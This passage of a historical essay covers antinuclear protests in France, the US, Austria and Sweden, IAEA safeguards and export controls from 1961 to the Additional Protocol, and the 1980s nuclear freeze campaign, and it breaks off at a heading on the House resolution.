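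The largest French confrontation was at Creys-Malville, east of Lyon, where the government was building a big plutonium-fuelled reactor. A demonstration in July 1976 attracted some 20,000 people and went well. A year later 40,000 to 60,000 came. Police fired grenades at the crowd, killing a young teacher, Vital Michalon, and injuring about a hundred people. By Kolb's account the movement never fully recovered, and the government did not change its nuclear policy. Opponents also sued over more than fourteen planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and lost nearly every case. France had no atomic energy law that set out principles of safety, so they could usually challenge only mistakes in procedure.

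The Clamshell Alliance trained its members in non-violence before they occupied the site of the Seabrook nuclear plant on the New Hampshire coast. About 2,000 people walked in at the end of April 1977. Police arrested 1,414 of them, and the state held hundreds in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks. The detentions brought the alliance far more publicity than the occupation could have. The alliance's supporters included radical environmentalists and fishermen who feared for their catch. Seabrook's owner eventually cancelled one of the two reactors and went bankrupt in 1988. The other reactor received its full licence in 1990.

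### The Austrian vote, Three Mile Island and the Swedish vote

Austria had finished building its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when the Social Democratic government called a referendum on opening it, expecting to win. On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent voted against, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. Conservative opposition leaders had urged people to vote no, although their party took no official side. Kolb thinks the antinuclear movement would almost certainly have lost without them and calls the result "sort of an accident". Parliament then banned nuclear power, and Zwentendorf never opened.

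At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at a reactor on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Workers had mistakenly left the valves on the backup pumps closed. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system that critics had doubted in 1972 came on automatically, but the operators thought the reactor was overfilling and shut it off. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but officials gave contradictory accounts for days. They advised about 3,500 people to leave, but roughly 150,000 left.

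After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, between 65,000 and 125,000 people marched in Washington on 6 May, and nearly 200,000 attended a rally in New York in September. In West Germany, farmers had set out for Hanover before the accident to protest against a plant at Gorleben that would have extracted plutonium from spent fuel. They arrived three days after the accident and joined a crowd of about 100,000. The state premier soon declared the plant politically impossible.

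In Sweden the Three Mile Island accident persuaded Olof Palme's Social Democrats to accept a referendum they had resisted. Disagreement over nuclear power had already broken up a coalition government in 1978. On 23 March 1980 Swedes chose among three options, none of which would have kept nuclear power indefinitely. One, which received 38.7 per cent of the vote, would have closed the six operating reactors within ten years. The other two, with 18.9 and 39.1 per cent, allowed twelve reactors and a later, gradual phase-out, and differed mainly over public ownership. Parliament set 2010 as the deadline for the phase-out. Sweden completed all twelve reactors by 1985 and was still running most of them in 2010.

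### Why American reactor orders collapsed

| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Year | Orders | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 | 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1966 | 20 | 0 | 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 | 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 1981 | 0 | 9 |
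| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 1982 | 0 | 18 |

These figures from the Energy Information Administration show that reactor orders collapsed in 1975, two years before the Seabrook occupation and four years before Three Mile Island. Earlier lawsuits and regulation are not enough to explain the collapse either, because utilities ordered more reactors in 1972 and 1973 than ever before, after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and during the cooling hearings.

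The biggest change after 1973 was slower growth in demand. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it in a decade. After the oil embargo, growth fell to around 3 per cent, which adds only about a third in a decade, so utilities had ordered plants they would not need. According to a government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities put off about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 because of their worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand.

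High interest rates hurt nuclear power more than coal, because most of a reactor's cost comes before it sells any electricity. A dollar borrowed at the start of a ten-year project grows to $1.63 at 5 per cent interest and to $2.59 at 10 per cent. High rates also made delay more expensive, so opponents who held up a plant for two years added more to its cost in 1980 than they would have in 1965.

Kolb therefore objects to treating economics and protest as rival explanations. He cites an estimate that the safety requirements of the 1970s doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of capacity and tripled the engineering work. He also cites a West German study that found court orders and changing rules had raised the cost of a kilowatt-hour from 6.1 to 14.7 pfennigs. The objection is fair, but protesters did not cause all of these costs. Regulators also tightened the rules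 after mishaps, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that a worker started with a candle. Utilities also slowed projects when they ran short of money or customers.

The reasons given for particular cancellations are similarly mixed. Power Magazine's *A Brief History of Abandoned U.S. Nuclear Projects* attributes the end of a Wisconsin reactor to weak demand growth and public opposition. Georgia Power blamed citizens and regulators when it cancelled two reactors in 1974, but the company had money troubles, which gave it an obvious reason to blame others.

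Researchers disagree about the effect of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that it halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40 per cent of all US cancellations up to 2010 came before the accident. The figures support Hultman and Koomey. Utilities cancelled 37 reactors in the four years before 1979 and 48 in the four years from 1979, which was hardly a turning point. The number of operable reactors also kept growing, from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, as companies finished plants already under construction. The accident may still have prevented a recovery in orders.

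American reactor orders would probably have collapsed in 1975 even without the movement. Protest and litigation probably had more effect on which of the plants already under way survived and how much they cost. French builders also faced expensive credit and slower growth in demand, but they kept building. Their customer was a state-owned utility backed by the government, and no court blocked its projects.

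### Kitschelt's comparison of four countries

Kitschelt compared France, Sweden, West Germany and the United States to find out why similar movements had different results. In all four countries, similar kinds of people opposed nuclear power, and similar alliances of companies and officials promoted it. He looked for the explanation in what he called political opportunity structures, the slow-changing features of a political system that help or hinder protest.

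His two main variables were openness and capacity. A system is open if new demands can easily reach decision-makers, for instance through several competing parties or a legislature independent of the government. A state has high capacity if it can carry out its decisions, which is easier when power is centralised, the government controls the industry and the courts rarely interfere.

| Country | Openness | Capacity | Typical protest | Result for nuclear power |
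|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Party politics, referendum | Government changed its policy |
| United States | Open | Weak | Lobbying, lawsuits, ballot measures | Delays and cancellations |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Occupations, mass demonstrations, lawsuits | Delays and stalemate |
| France | Closed | Strong | Occupations, mass demonstrations | Programme went ahead |

The openness of a political system mainly affected how people protested, since those who could get a hearing from parties or officials had less reason to occupy building sites. The government's capacity to carry out its policies affected what protesters achieved. The French and West German governments were both unreceptive, but in West Germany regional authorities and judges could delay a reactor. Kitschelt also counted other gains, such as new rights to take part in decisions and changes in the party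 system.

One theory, that governments protected nuclear power most where the country had no strong oil companies, fits France and the United States but not West Germany or Sweden. Like France, both had weak energy industries, yet they retreated from their nuclear plans.

With only one country for each combination, Kitschelt could not rule out other national peculiarities. In *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, Rucht compared three of the same countries and found the concept too simple to explain the variety of protest. Kolb tested it on eighteen countries, measuring opponents' success by the share of intended reactors that each country failed to build or keep running before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Openness made no significant difference across the whole group, but it did matter once he removed Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had never started a nuclear programme.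 He suggests that governments that had not yet invested anything could easily drop their plans, whereas elsewhere opponents needed courts or regional governments to obstruct them. Splits within and between the main parties had the strongest association with success, while the strength of the protests had no significant association by itself.

Cancelled reactors are an imperfect measure of a movement's success. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak) reports that in 1974 Britain planned to get 43 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, but by 1988 it got only 19 per cent. Britain's antinuclear movement was very weak, and problems within the industry caused most of the delays. West Germany had one of the strongest movements but still reached 34 per cent, against a planned 47 per cent. France slightly exceeded its plan of 68 per cent.

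Koopmans and Duyvendak also doubt that public opinion decided these outcomes. In 1978 opponents of nuclear power slightly outnumbered supporters in France, while supporters led by 24 percentage points in Italy. By 1987 a small majority in France supported nuclear power and a large majority in Italy opposed it. They conclude that opinion followed events, as people came to accept reactors they could not stop. The Chernobyl accident complicates the comparison because it happened between the two surveys, but it cannot explain why the French became more favourable.

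### How much the campaigners said about weapons

Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* interprets the protests as a sign that nuclear power had never fully separated from its military side. This is plausible for the fear of radiation, but there is much less evidence that the protest groups worked on weapons or proliferation. They mostly objected to accidents, waste, warm water discharged from plants and the loss of land, or disputed who had the right to decide. The law reinforced this focus because judges could consider whether a reactor was safe or properly licensed, but not whether the technology might help another country build a bomb.

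Some activists linked nuclear power to nuclear weapons. Mobilization for Survival, an American coalition founded in 1977, opposed both. Plutonium was an issue in the protests at Malville and Gorleben, though West German campaigners worried at least as much that guarding it would require a police state. President Carter was more concerned about proliferation than most protesters were, and it was one of his main reasons for opposing plutonium-fuelled reactors. On 27 March 1979, hours before the Three Mile Island accident began, the Harrisburg Center for Peace and Justice decided to ask the state health department for more information about the plant's low-level radioactive emissions.

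## What strengthened IAEA safeguards and export controls

Between 1961 and 1978, governments repeatedly tightened the rules for keeping civilian nuclear material out of weapons. IAEA inspectors gained access to many more plants, and exporting countries set conditions on what they sold. Opponents of nuclear power stations seldom asked for better inspections, and the officials involved wrote mostly about West Germany, India and commercial rivalry. Public pressure is easiest to find in the American debate over whether to use plutonium as reactor fuel.

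### How safeguards work

A government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, how much, where it is and what it is for, and the agency then checks, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* explains. The check is largely bookkeeping. Each plant keeps accounts of the material that enters and leaves. Inspectors count items such as fuel assemblies, take their own measurements, and compare the results with the operator's records, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The gap between the books and the measured stock is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the formula:

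MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock the operator measures at the end. At most reactors the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count, so MUF should be zero. But a reprocessing plant handles plutonium as liquid and powder. Some of it sticks to the pipes and every measurement is slightly off, so MUF is almost never exactly zero.

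Take two imaginary plants that process plutonium, one ten times the size of the other:

| Kilograms of plutonium | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start of the year (PB) | 20 | 200 |
| Received (X) | 80 | 800 |
| Shipped out (Y) | 75 | 750 |
| Stock according to the books (PB + X − Y) | 25 | 250 |
| Stock as measured (PE) | 24 | 240 |
| MUF | 1 | 10 |

If the measurements at each plant have a standard error of 1 per cent of the plutonium received, or 0.8 kilograms at the small plant and 8 at the large one, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, about one year in five. The gap hardly matters at the small plant, because 1 kilogram is too little for a bomb. At the large plant, it exceeds the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity, and inspectors could not tell from the accounts whether anyone had taken the plutonium.

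A government could also cheat, for example by overstating shipments, borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, or replacing fuel assemblies with dummies, all methods listed in the IAEA glossary. Inspectors therefore use seals to show whether anyone has opened a container and cameras to record what happens between visits. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and made 3,136 checks in the field.

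How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The glossary's estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Reprocessing spent fuel therefore removes most of the warning time. Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from taking its own material, so safeguards are useful only if other governments find out early enough to respond.

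### The weak rules of 1961 and the Soviet change of mind

The United States created most of the early demand for safeguards. By the end of 1959 it had agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy with 42 countries, all of which had to accept controls in return. The main account of what followed is *Nuclear Safeguards* by Fischer (2007), a South African diplomat who helped draft the IAEA's statute and ran its external relations from 1957 to 1982.

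In January 1959 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved its first safeguards agreement, for a small Japanese reactor, after a long argument. The Soviet Union compared safeguards to a "spider's web" for trapping developing countries. India and its supporters distrusted any controls on their new nuclear programmes, and some West European governments wanted to protect Euratom, their own inspectorate. To get general rules through the board in 1961, supporters of safeguards had to accept many limits on inspectors. Inspectors had to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit. The host government chose their point of arrival and their routes, and could have officials accompany them everywhere.

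Public alarm about nuclear weapons could coexist with weak inspections, as it did in 1961, when protest against fallout was near its height. The protesters wanted governments to stop testing, and better accounting for nuclear material at a Japanese reactor would not have advanced that goal.

In 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly began supporting safeguards. Fischer suggests three reasons: relations with the West had eased after the Cuban missile crisis, China had become Moscow's harshest critic after receiving Soviet help with its bomb, and, most importantly, Soviet leaders were worried about West Germany's nuclear programme. The IAEA's board then adopted a much broader safeguards system in 1965 and extended it until, by 1968, it covered almost every type of nuclear plant except enrichment plants. The United States, Canada and Britain could now ask the IAEA to monitor the reactors they sold.

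The new system covered only the reactors and fuel that a supplier had delivered under safeguards, so a country could build another reactor by itself and keep inspectors out. Protesters may have had a small, indirect influence on the Soviet change, if they helped bring about the test ban and the test ban improved relations. Fear of a West German bomb would probably have caused the change without them.

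### The full-scope agreement of 1971

The plant-by-plant system could not provide the full-scope safeguards the NPT required. In April 1970, a month after the treaty entered into force, the IAEA board set up a committee to write a model agreement. About 50 states took part, and the committee met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971, according to *The History of the Starting Point* (Vestergaard, 2016). The IAEA published the result as INFCIRC/153, which is still the basis of full-scope safeguards.

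Industrial states without nuclear weapons had the most bargaining power. The NPT would have been worth little without West Germany and Japan, and both had made ratification depend on acceptable safeguards. As in the NPT talks, their main concerns were commercial secrecy and unequal treatment. In *Safeguards*, which also presented the views of four other negotiators, the West German delegate Ungerer (1971) was pleased with the "guarantees against undue interference" that his side had won.

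Inspectors would normally go only to "strategic points", which the agency and the government had chosen in advance as places where inspectors could easily measure or observe the material. A government could refuse a particular inspector. The rules limited routine inspection for each type of plant, from one visit a year at a small research reactor to several person-years at a large plant handling plutonium, which was enough to keep inspectors there continuously. The agency would rely heavily on each country's accounting system but could verify the figures independently. It could also ask for a special inspection if routine visits did not provide enough information.

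Ryukichi Imai, another contributor to the same collection, worked for the Japan Atomic Power Company, which had its own reactors to protect from intrusion. He thought safeguards should not be "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder" and preferred statistical analysis to frequent visits. He also compared nuclear safeguards with pollution control, since both dealt with technology that could threaten people's wellbeing if left alone. None of the five articles mentions protesters or voters. They were written for the IAEA's own magazine, where delegates were more likely to praise each other, and the British delegate recalls that they ended their work by singing a "Safeguards' Song". But his anecdotes also fit a negotiation among officials and technicians that few outsiders followed.

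The 1971 agreement extended safeguards to a country's whole nuclear industry but limited what inspectors could do there. In practice, they checked only the material and plants that the government had declared. Fischer says that restricting inspectors to declared material and strategic points "proved crucial". The pressure from outside government that can be traced in these talks came from companies, which wanted less inspection.

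West Germany and its neighbours still had a strong reason to accept the result. According to Fischer, the NPT's export rule meant in practice that the United States could not legally keep fuelling Belgian, Italian and West German reactors until those countries joined the treaty and accepted full-scope safeguards.

### India's test and the London suppliers

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had provided heavy water for it. Canada had agreed to the sale before the IAEA existed, and the agency did not inspect the reactor. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

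The export controls that followed were partly a response to India, as Asterisk lists them, but work on them had begun earlier. From 1971 a group of exporters met in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to decide which items should require safeguards under the NPT. They had agreed on this "trigger list" by 1972, but Soviet delays held up its publication until August 1974 (Sarkar, 2019, *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*). The controls had two large gaps. The list left out enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France, a major exporter, had not signed the NPT and did not belong to the group.

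Before India's test, American officials already wanted to fill both gaps. The National Security Council's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974), dated 25 March, proposed talks with other suppliers about enrichment and reprocessing. The test made the proposal more urgent, which helps explain the speed of the response. It also helped win over Kissinger, who, like Nixon, had been dismissive of the NPT.

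According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), Kissinger chose a "low visibility" meeting of the main exporters over a large, well-publicised conference. He did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote" while other countries did nothing. His advisers argued that more nuclear states would make war more likely and reduce American influence, and that even "subnational groups" might one day threaten the country with nuclear violence.

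The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan first met in London in April 1975, and later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France had agreed to attend after months of secret talks, on the condition that the group decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential.

Canada, embarrassed by India's nuclear test, wanted exporters to sell only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards. France refused because this would have imposed the NPT's obligations on countries that, like France, had rejected the treaty. Kissinger would not risk losing French cooperation, so he stayed out of the argument. Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau complained to him about "crass business interests" that saw proliferation as insoluble and wanted to keep selling.

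In November 1975 the seven countries agreed on voluntary guidelines. Buyers would promise not to make nuclear explosives and would protect nuclear material from theft. Anything on an expanded trigger list, which now included enrichment and reprocessing technology, would need IAEA safeguards. Suppliers would use "restraint" in selling the most sensitive technology, but the guidelines did not ban such sales.

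The Nuclear Suppliers Group met in secret, so campaigners had little chance to lobby it. In 1977 its members decided to let the IAEA publish their guidelines, which it did in February 1978. They wanted to answer developing countries, which complained that a "secret cartel" was controlling nuclear trade too strictly.

### The sales to Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors and the technology to enrich uranium and separate plutonium. France had contracts to supply reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. The London guidelines did not cover deals already signed, so Washington had to oppose each one separately.

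The United States had more success persuading France than West Germany to restrict nuclear exports. President Giscard d'Estaing was more worried about proliferation than his Gaullist rivals and the French atomic energy commission were, and in 1976 he set up a council to control nuclear exports. American pressure persuaded South Korea to withdraw from its contract for a French reprocessing plant. In December 1976 France said it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and it later abandoned its project in Pakistan. West Germany kept its agreement with Brazil. Cleary reviews these cases in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* and thinks they give little reason for optimism about American persuasion.

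Sarkar finds that strong opposition to reactors at home, including the occupation at Wyhl, forced West German companies to look for customers abroad, which counts against the idea that protesters advanced nonproliferation. West Germany's share of nuclear plants exported to non-communist countries rose from 7.5 per cent in the late 1960s to 20 per cent in the late 1970s.

Protest is unlikely to have caused the Brazilian sale itself, because the Wyhl occupation began only four months before the signing. France's export share also grew, from 5.5 to 18 per cent, while its government overrode protesters and kept building at home. West Germany and France both had other reasons to export. Oil had become expensive, and in July 1974 the United States stopped signing new long-term contracts to supply enriched fuel, which encouraged Europeans to develop and sell their own technology. Protest more plausibly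 helps explain why West Germany kept the Brazilian contract after 1976, as courts halted work on its plants at home.

### Lawsuits, the 1976 election and American plutonium

The American nuclear industry had long expected to extract plutonium from spent fuel and reuse it. Environmental lawyers and scientists challenged this plan, and their campaign is the strongest case for public influence on nonproliferation policy in the 1970s. In September 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, which specialised in lawsuits, published *The Plutonium Decision*, a report on the plan's risks (Speth, Tamplin and Cochran, 1974). Arthur Tamplin had already attacked the government's radiation limits with John Gofman.

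The National Environmental Policy Act gave opponents another opportunity. In 1974 the AEC decided that it could not permit large-scale reprocessing without studying its environmental effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*. The president's own Council on Environmental Quality then criticised the draft study for neglecting the danger of proliferation, the available safeguards and alternative sources of energy. The staff had to reassess the study and add an analysis of these risks, according to a later court opinion published by Justia. In 1976 a federal appeals court barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from licensing commercial activities related to plutonium fuel until it had finished the study. The court upheld its decision later that year (Environmental Law Reporter, 1976).

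In the summer of 1976, the White House was still considering a programme to start reprocessing. Scowcroft and Cannon (1976), two of President Ford's senior advisers, sent him a recommendation from the energy research agency and urged him to begin work on it at once. Ford then ordered a review of nuclear policy under Robert Fri, the agency's deputy head. Staff notes on setting up the review include a reminder about the "need to control expectations" (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *Nuclear Policy Statement*).

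On 25 September Jimmy Carter, Ford's opponent in the November election, promised to stop the large reprocessing plant under construction at Barnwell, South Carolina, unless it was needed, safe and under multinational control. Ford's staff worried about appearing to react. White House (1976) notes from October list reasons not to issue a statement that day, including that it "would look like the last minute" and that Ford did not yet know his own report well enough. Ford made the announcement on 28 October, five days before the election.

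Ford (1976) acknowledged in *Statement on Nuclear Policy* that recycled plutonium could generate more power, but he put nonproliferation first and said the United States would reprocess fuel only if this was consistent with its international aims. Officials said at a briefing that the delay in domestic reprocessing was meant to "support and be in harmony with" the policy abroad (transcript, Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library). Carter went further on 7 April 1977 and put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely, and Barnwell never opened as a reprocessing plant.

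The lawsuits probably mattered most by delaying the use of plutonium fuel. If companies had been using it by 1976, Ford would have had to close an existing business, and a delay would have cost much more. Electoral competition best explains why Ford changed direction within about four months, though this was more a contest between candidates than a response to popular demand. A critic of the policy, writing for PBS, recalls that few people noticed Carter's September speech and that those who did took it for campaign rhetoric.

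Carter's decision against reprocessing had other causes too. India had shown that a country could make a nuclear explosive with plutonium from a civilian reactor, and the United States could hardly ask France and West Germany to stop selling reprocessing plants while it opened one itself. American reprocessing companies were also struggling. One had closed its plant after regulators demanded stronger protection against earthquakes, and General Electric had abandoned another without ever running it. Keeny, who defends the decision in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*, stresses how sharply it broke with what nuclear planners had long assumed. The campaigners helped make that break possible, but without India's test, Carter would have found it much harder to present plutonium as a danger to peace.

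### How far American policy reached the IAEA

Congress turned the concern about exports into law. In 1976, an amendment by Senator Stuart Symington cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without full-scope safeguards. In March 1978, Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports and required American consent before a customer could pass on American material.

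The 1978 Act gave countries outside the NPT a reason to accept IAEA inspection of all their plants, but it did not expand what inspectors could do there. American leverage was also shrinking, since customers who disliked the conditions could increasingly buy from Europe. Developing countries and nuclear companies had attacked the American approach at a conference in Iran in April 1977.

Washington also asked the London suppliers to adopt full-scope safeguards. Ford and Carter differed more on this than on plutonium, because Kissinger had declined to press the French. Even so, American officials privately told the British in November 1976 that the two administrations' policies might be closer than the campaign had suggested, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023). France and West Germany remained opposed. The French talked of leaving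 the group, which stopped meeting for more than a decade after 1978.

Carter also tried persuasion. In October 1977 his government launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, in which suppliers and customers studied the risks of plutonium for two years. Britain, France and Japan kept reprocessing. The American campaign against plutonium changed policy only in the United States and perhaps tightened US export terms, while the IAEA's inspectors continued to work under the 1971 rules.

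### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme. Iraq had ratified the NPT in 1969 and accepted full-scope safeguards, and IAEA inspectors had visited its declared sites without finding the secret ones. The 1971 agreement had left them poorly equipped to look elsewhere. Baker reports that the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants, and that Iraq's near success drove governments to strengthen it.

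In 1993 the IAEA began a reform known as Programme 93+2. The agency put some measures into effect under its existing powers and asked governments for new authority for the others. This led to the model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it has to report on nuclear-related work as well as nuclear material, and has to let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors can also collect samples of dust, soil and water there, and laboratories can check them for traces of uranium or plutonium that reveal work a government has hidden.

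The negotiators spent relatively little time on the fundamental question of whether the agency needed new legal authority for these measures, according to a study quoted in Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014). Governments either wanted explicit new powers or seemed willing to go ahead anyway. In 1970 and 1971 many of the same countries had bargained for months over how often an inspector could visit. The exporters also resumed their meetings and made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, which Canada had proposed in 1975.

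The largest increase in inspectors' powers therefore came after the mass movements of the 1970s and 1980s had faded. The reforms also match the failures that prompted them much more closely than they match protesters' demands. Exporters tightened their terms after India misused imported technology, and inspectors gained the power to search for undeclared plants after Iraq was found to have hidden some.

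But a shock did not always lead to stronger safeguards. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor under IAEA safeguards, and the inspection rules stayed the same. Americans who had recently worked as IAEA inspectors joined a public argument about whether the agency would have noticed Iraq misusing the reactor. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) describes the American government's response, which included a detailed review of how negotiators had written the 1971 agreement. Officials finished the review in 1984, classified it as confidential and did not release it until 1996.

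The evidence was stronger in 1991 because inspectors had found an actual weapons programme. The end of the Cold War had also made cooperation easier, and Fischer connects it with the wider acceptance of safeguards in the early 1990s, when Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear weapons options and South Africa gave up its bombs. Shocks explain the timing and content of the main reforms better than protest does, though governments also had to be willing to respond.

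Governments were willing to strengthen safeguards and export controls only up to a point. Madden, in *Viewpoint*, reports that safeguards now apply in 192 states. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, however, and 142 states had it in force in 2023. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, reports that a proposed agreement on American nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia neither requires the protocol nor bars the country from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel.

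## The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s as a comparison

The largest protests against nuclear weapons came after governments had concluded the test ban, the NPT and SALT. In the early 1980s, Americans campaigned for a nuclear freeze and West Europeans marched against new American missiles in their countries. These protests cannot have influenced those earlier agreements, but they are a useful comparison because historians can read what President Reagan's staff wrote about them at the time. People who want to halt AI development, such as Lovely, also cite the freeze more than the earlier campaigns. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

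### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg started out as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm, where she learned that the Americans had held out for seven inspections a year in the test ban talks and the Soviets for three. She wondered, "Why not compromise on five?", as Martin (2011) recounts in *Calling to Halt*. By 1979 she was a doctoral student at MIT and regularly spoke to peace groups, some of which wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them that December that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop.

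In April 1980 Forsberg's institute and three peace organisations published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. SALT had limited launchers but left room for thousands more warheads. Forsberg counted 50,000 nuclear weapons on the two sides and plans for 20,000 more, which a freeze would have stopped. In *Dr Strangelove Lives On*, Evangelista (2026) links her proposal to the Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal's complaint that SALT was a "game of disarmament".

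Forsberg told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that her goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people". She thought most people avoided campaigns that involved technical arguments about one weapon or asked only their own country to act. The fate of SALT II, which few Americans could explain, supports her view of technical arguments, and polls support her view that the proposal had to apply to both sides. One poll found that 72 per cent favoured a freeze, but that opinion roughly reversed if the freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. Americans had made the same distinction about a test ban in the 1950s.

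Support for a freeze averaged 72 per cent across five polls in 1983, about the same as the year before. In the late 1970s a similar share had favoured an arms agreement with the Soviet Union. The campaign therefore probably changed few minds about the principle of such an agreement. It gave people who already wanted one a specific proposal to vote for when they were becoming more afraid of war.

### The ballots and the New York rally

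Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, led the campaign for the first freeze ballot measures, in western Massachusetts in November 1980. Voters there approved the freeze, even in most of the towns that voted for Reagan the same day.

Reagan's administration then frightened many more people into supporting the campaign. The president said he could imagine an exchange of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe that did not lead to all-out war. His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, spoke of firing a nuclear weapon as a demonstration. In a September 1981 Gallup poll cited by Cortright (2022) in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, 70 per cent of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility.

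| Date | Voters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Three state senate districts in Massachusetts | Freeze passed in 59 of 62 towns |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | Passed in 159 of 180 towns |
| September 1982 | Wisconsin | Passed |
| November 1982 | Nine other states | Passed in all except Arizona |

On 12 June 1982 a crowd marched to Central Park in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament. Cortright, who led SANE at the time, gives the common estimate of one million. Martin puts the crowd at about 750,000, and Weigel, in *A Long March*, gives a range of 500,000 to a million. Even the lowest figure is 25 times the attendance at SANE's New York rally in 1960.

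The 1982 referendums covered about a third of the American electorate. Some 18 million people voted on the freeze, and 60 per cent of them supported it. The result in California was much closer, 52 to 48 per cent, although the businessman Harold Willens had worked to make the measure as inoffensive as possible. He added wording about verification and removed a demand to spend the weapons money on social needs, which polls suggested might lose nearly ten per cent of the vote. Administration officials toured the state to oppose the measure, and the actor Charlton Heston appeared in a television advertisement against it. The narrow margin suggests that some of the support in the polls could fall once people heard the other side, much as support for SALT II had in 1979.

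### The churches

According to Wittner, every major American religious body except the fundamentalist denominations supported the freeze. The Catholic bishops worried the White House most, because Reagan had only narrowly won the Catholic vote in 1980. Their pastoral letter of May 1983 supported "immediate bilateral agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment" of new nuclear weapons, which was nearly Forsberg's wording, though it did not endorse the campaign by name.

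Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* traces the official response through papers from the Reagan Library. An anonymous letter circulated in the administration in December 1982 with advice to use abortion, on which the bishops agreed with Reagan, to draw Catholics' attention away from the freeze. Evangelicals were divided. The television preacher Jerry Falwell campaigned against the freeze and Billy Graham spoke for it, while a Gallup poll found evangelicals in favour by more than three to one. Reagan attacked the freeze in his "evil empire" speech to an evangelical convention in March 1983.

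### How the White House responded

In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" the administration faced. David Gergen, the communications director, later recalled that many of his colleagues saw it as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, then Clark's deputy, chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies, and asked them to speak against the freeze around the country.

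Some of Reagan's aides preferred to borrow the freeze movement's language. In April 1982, Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." In November he claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

### The House resolution and the campaign's decline

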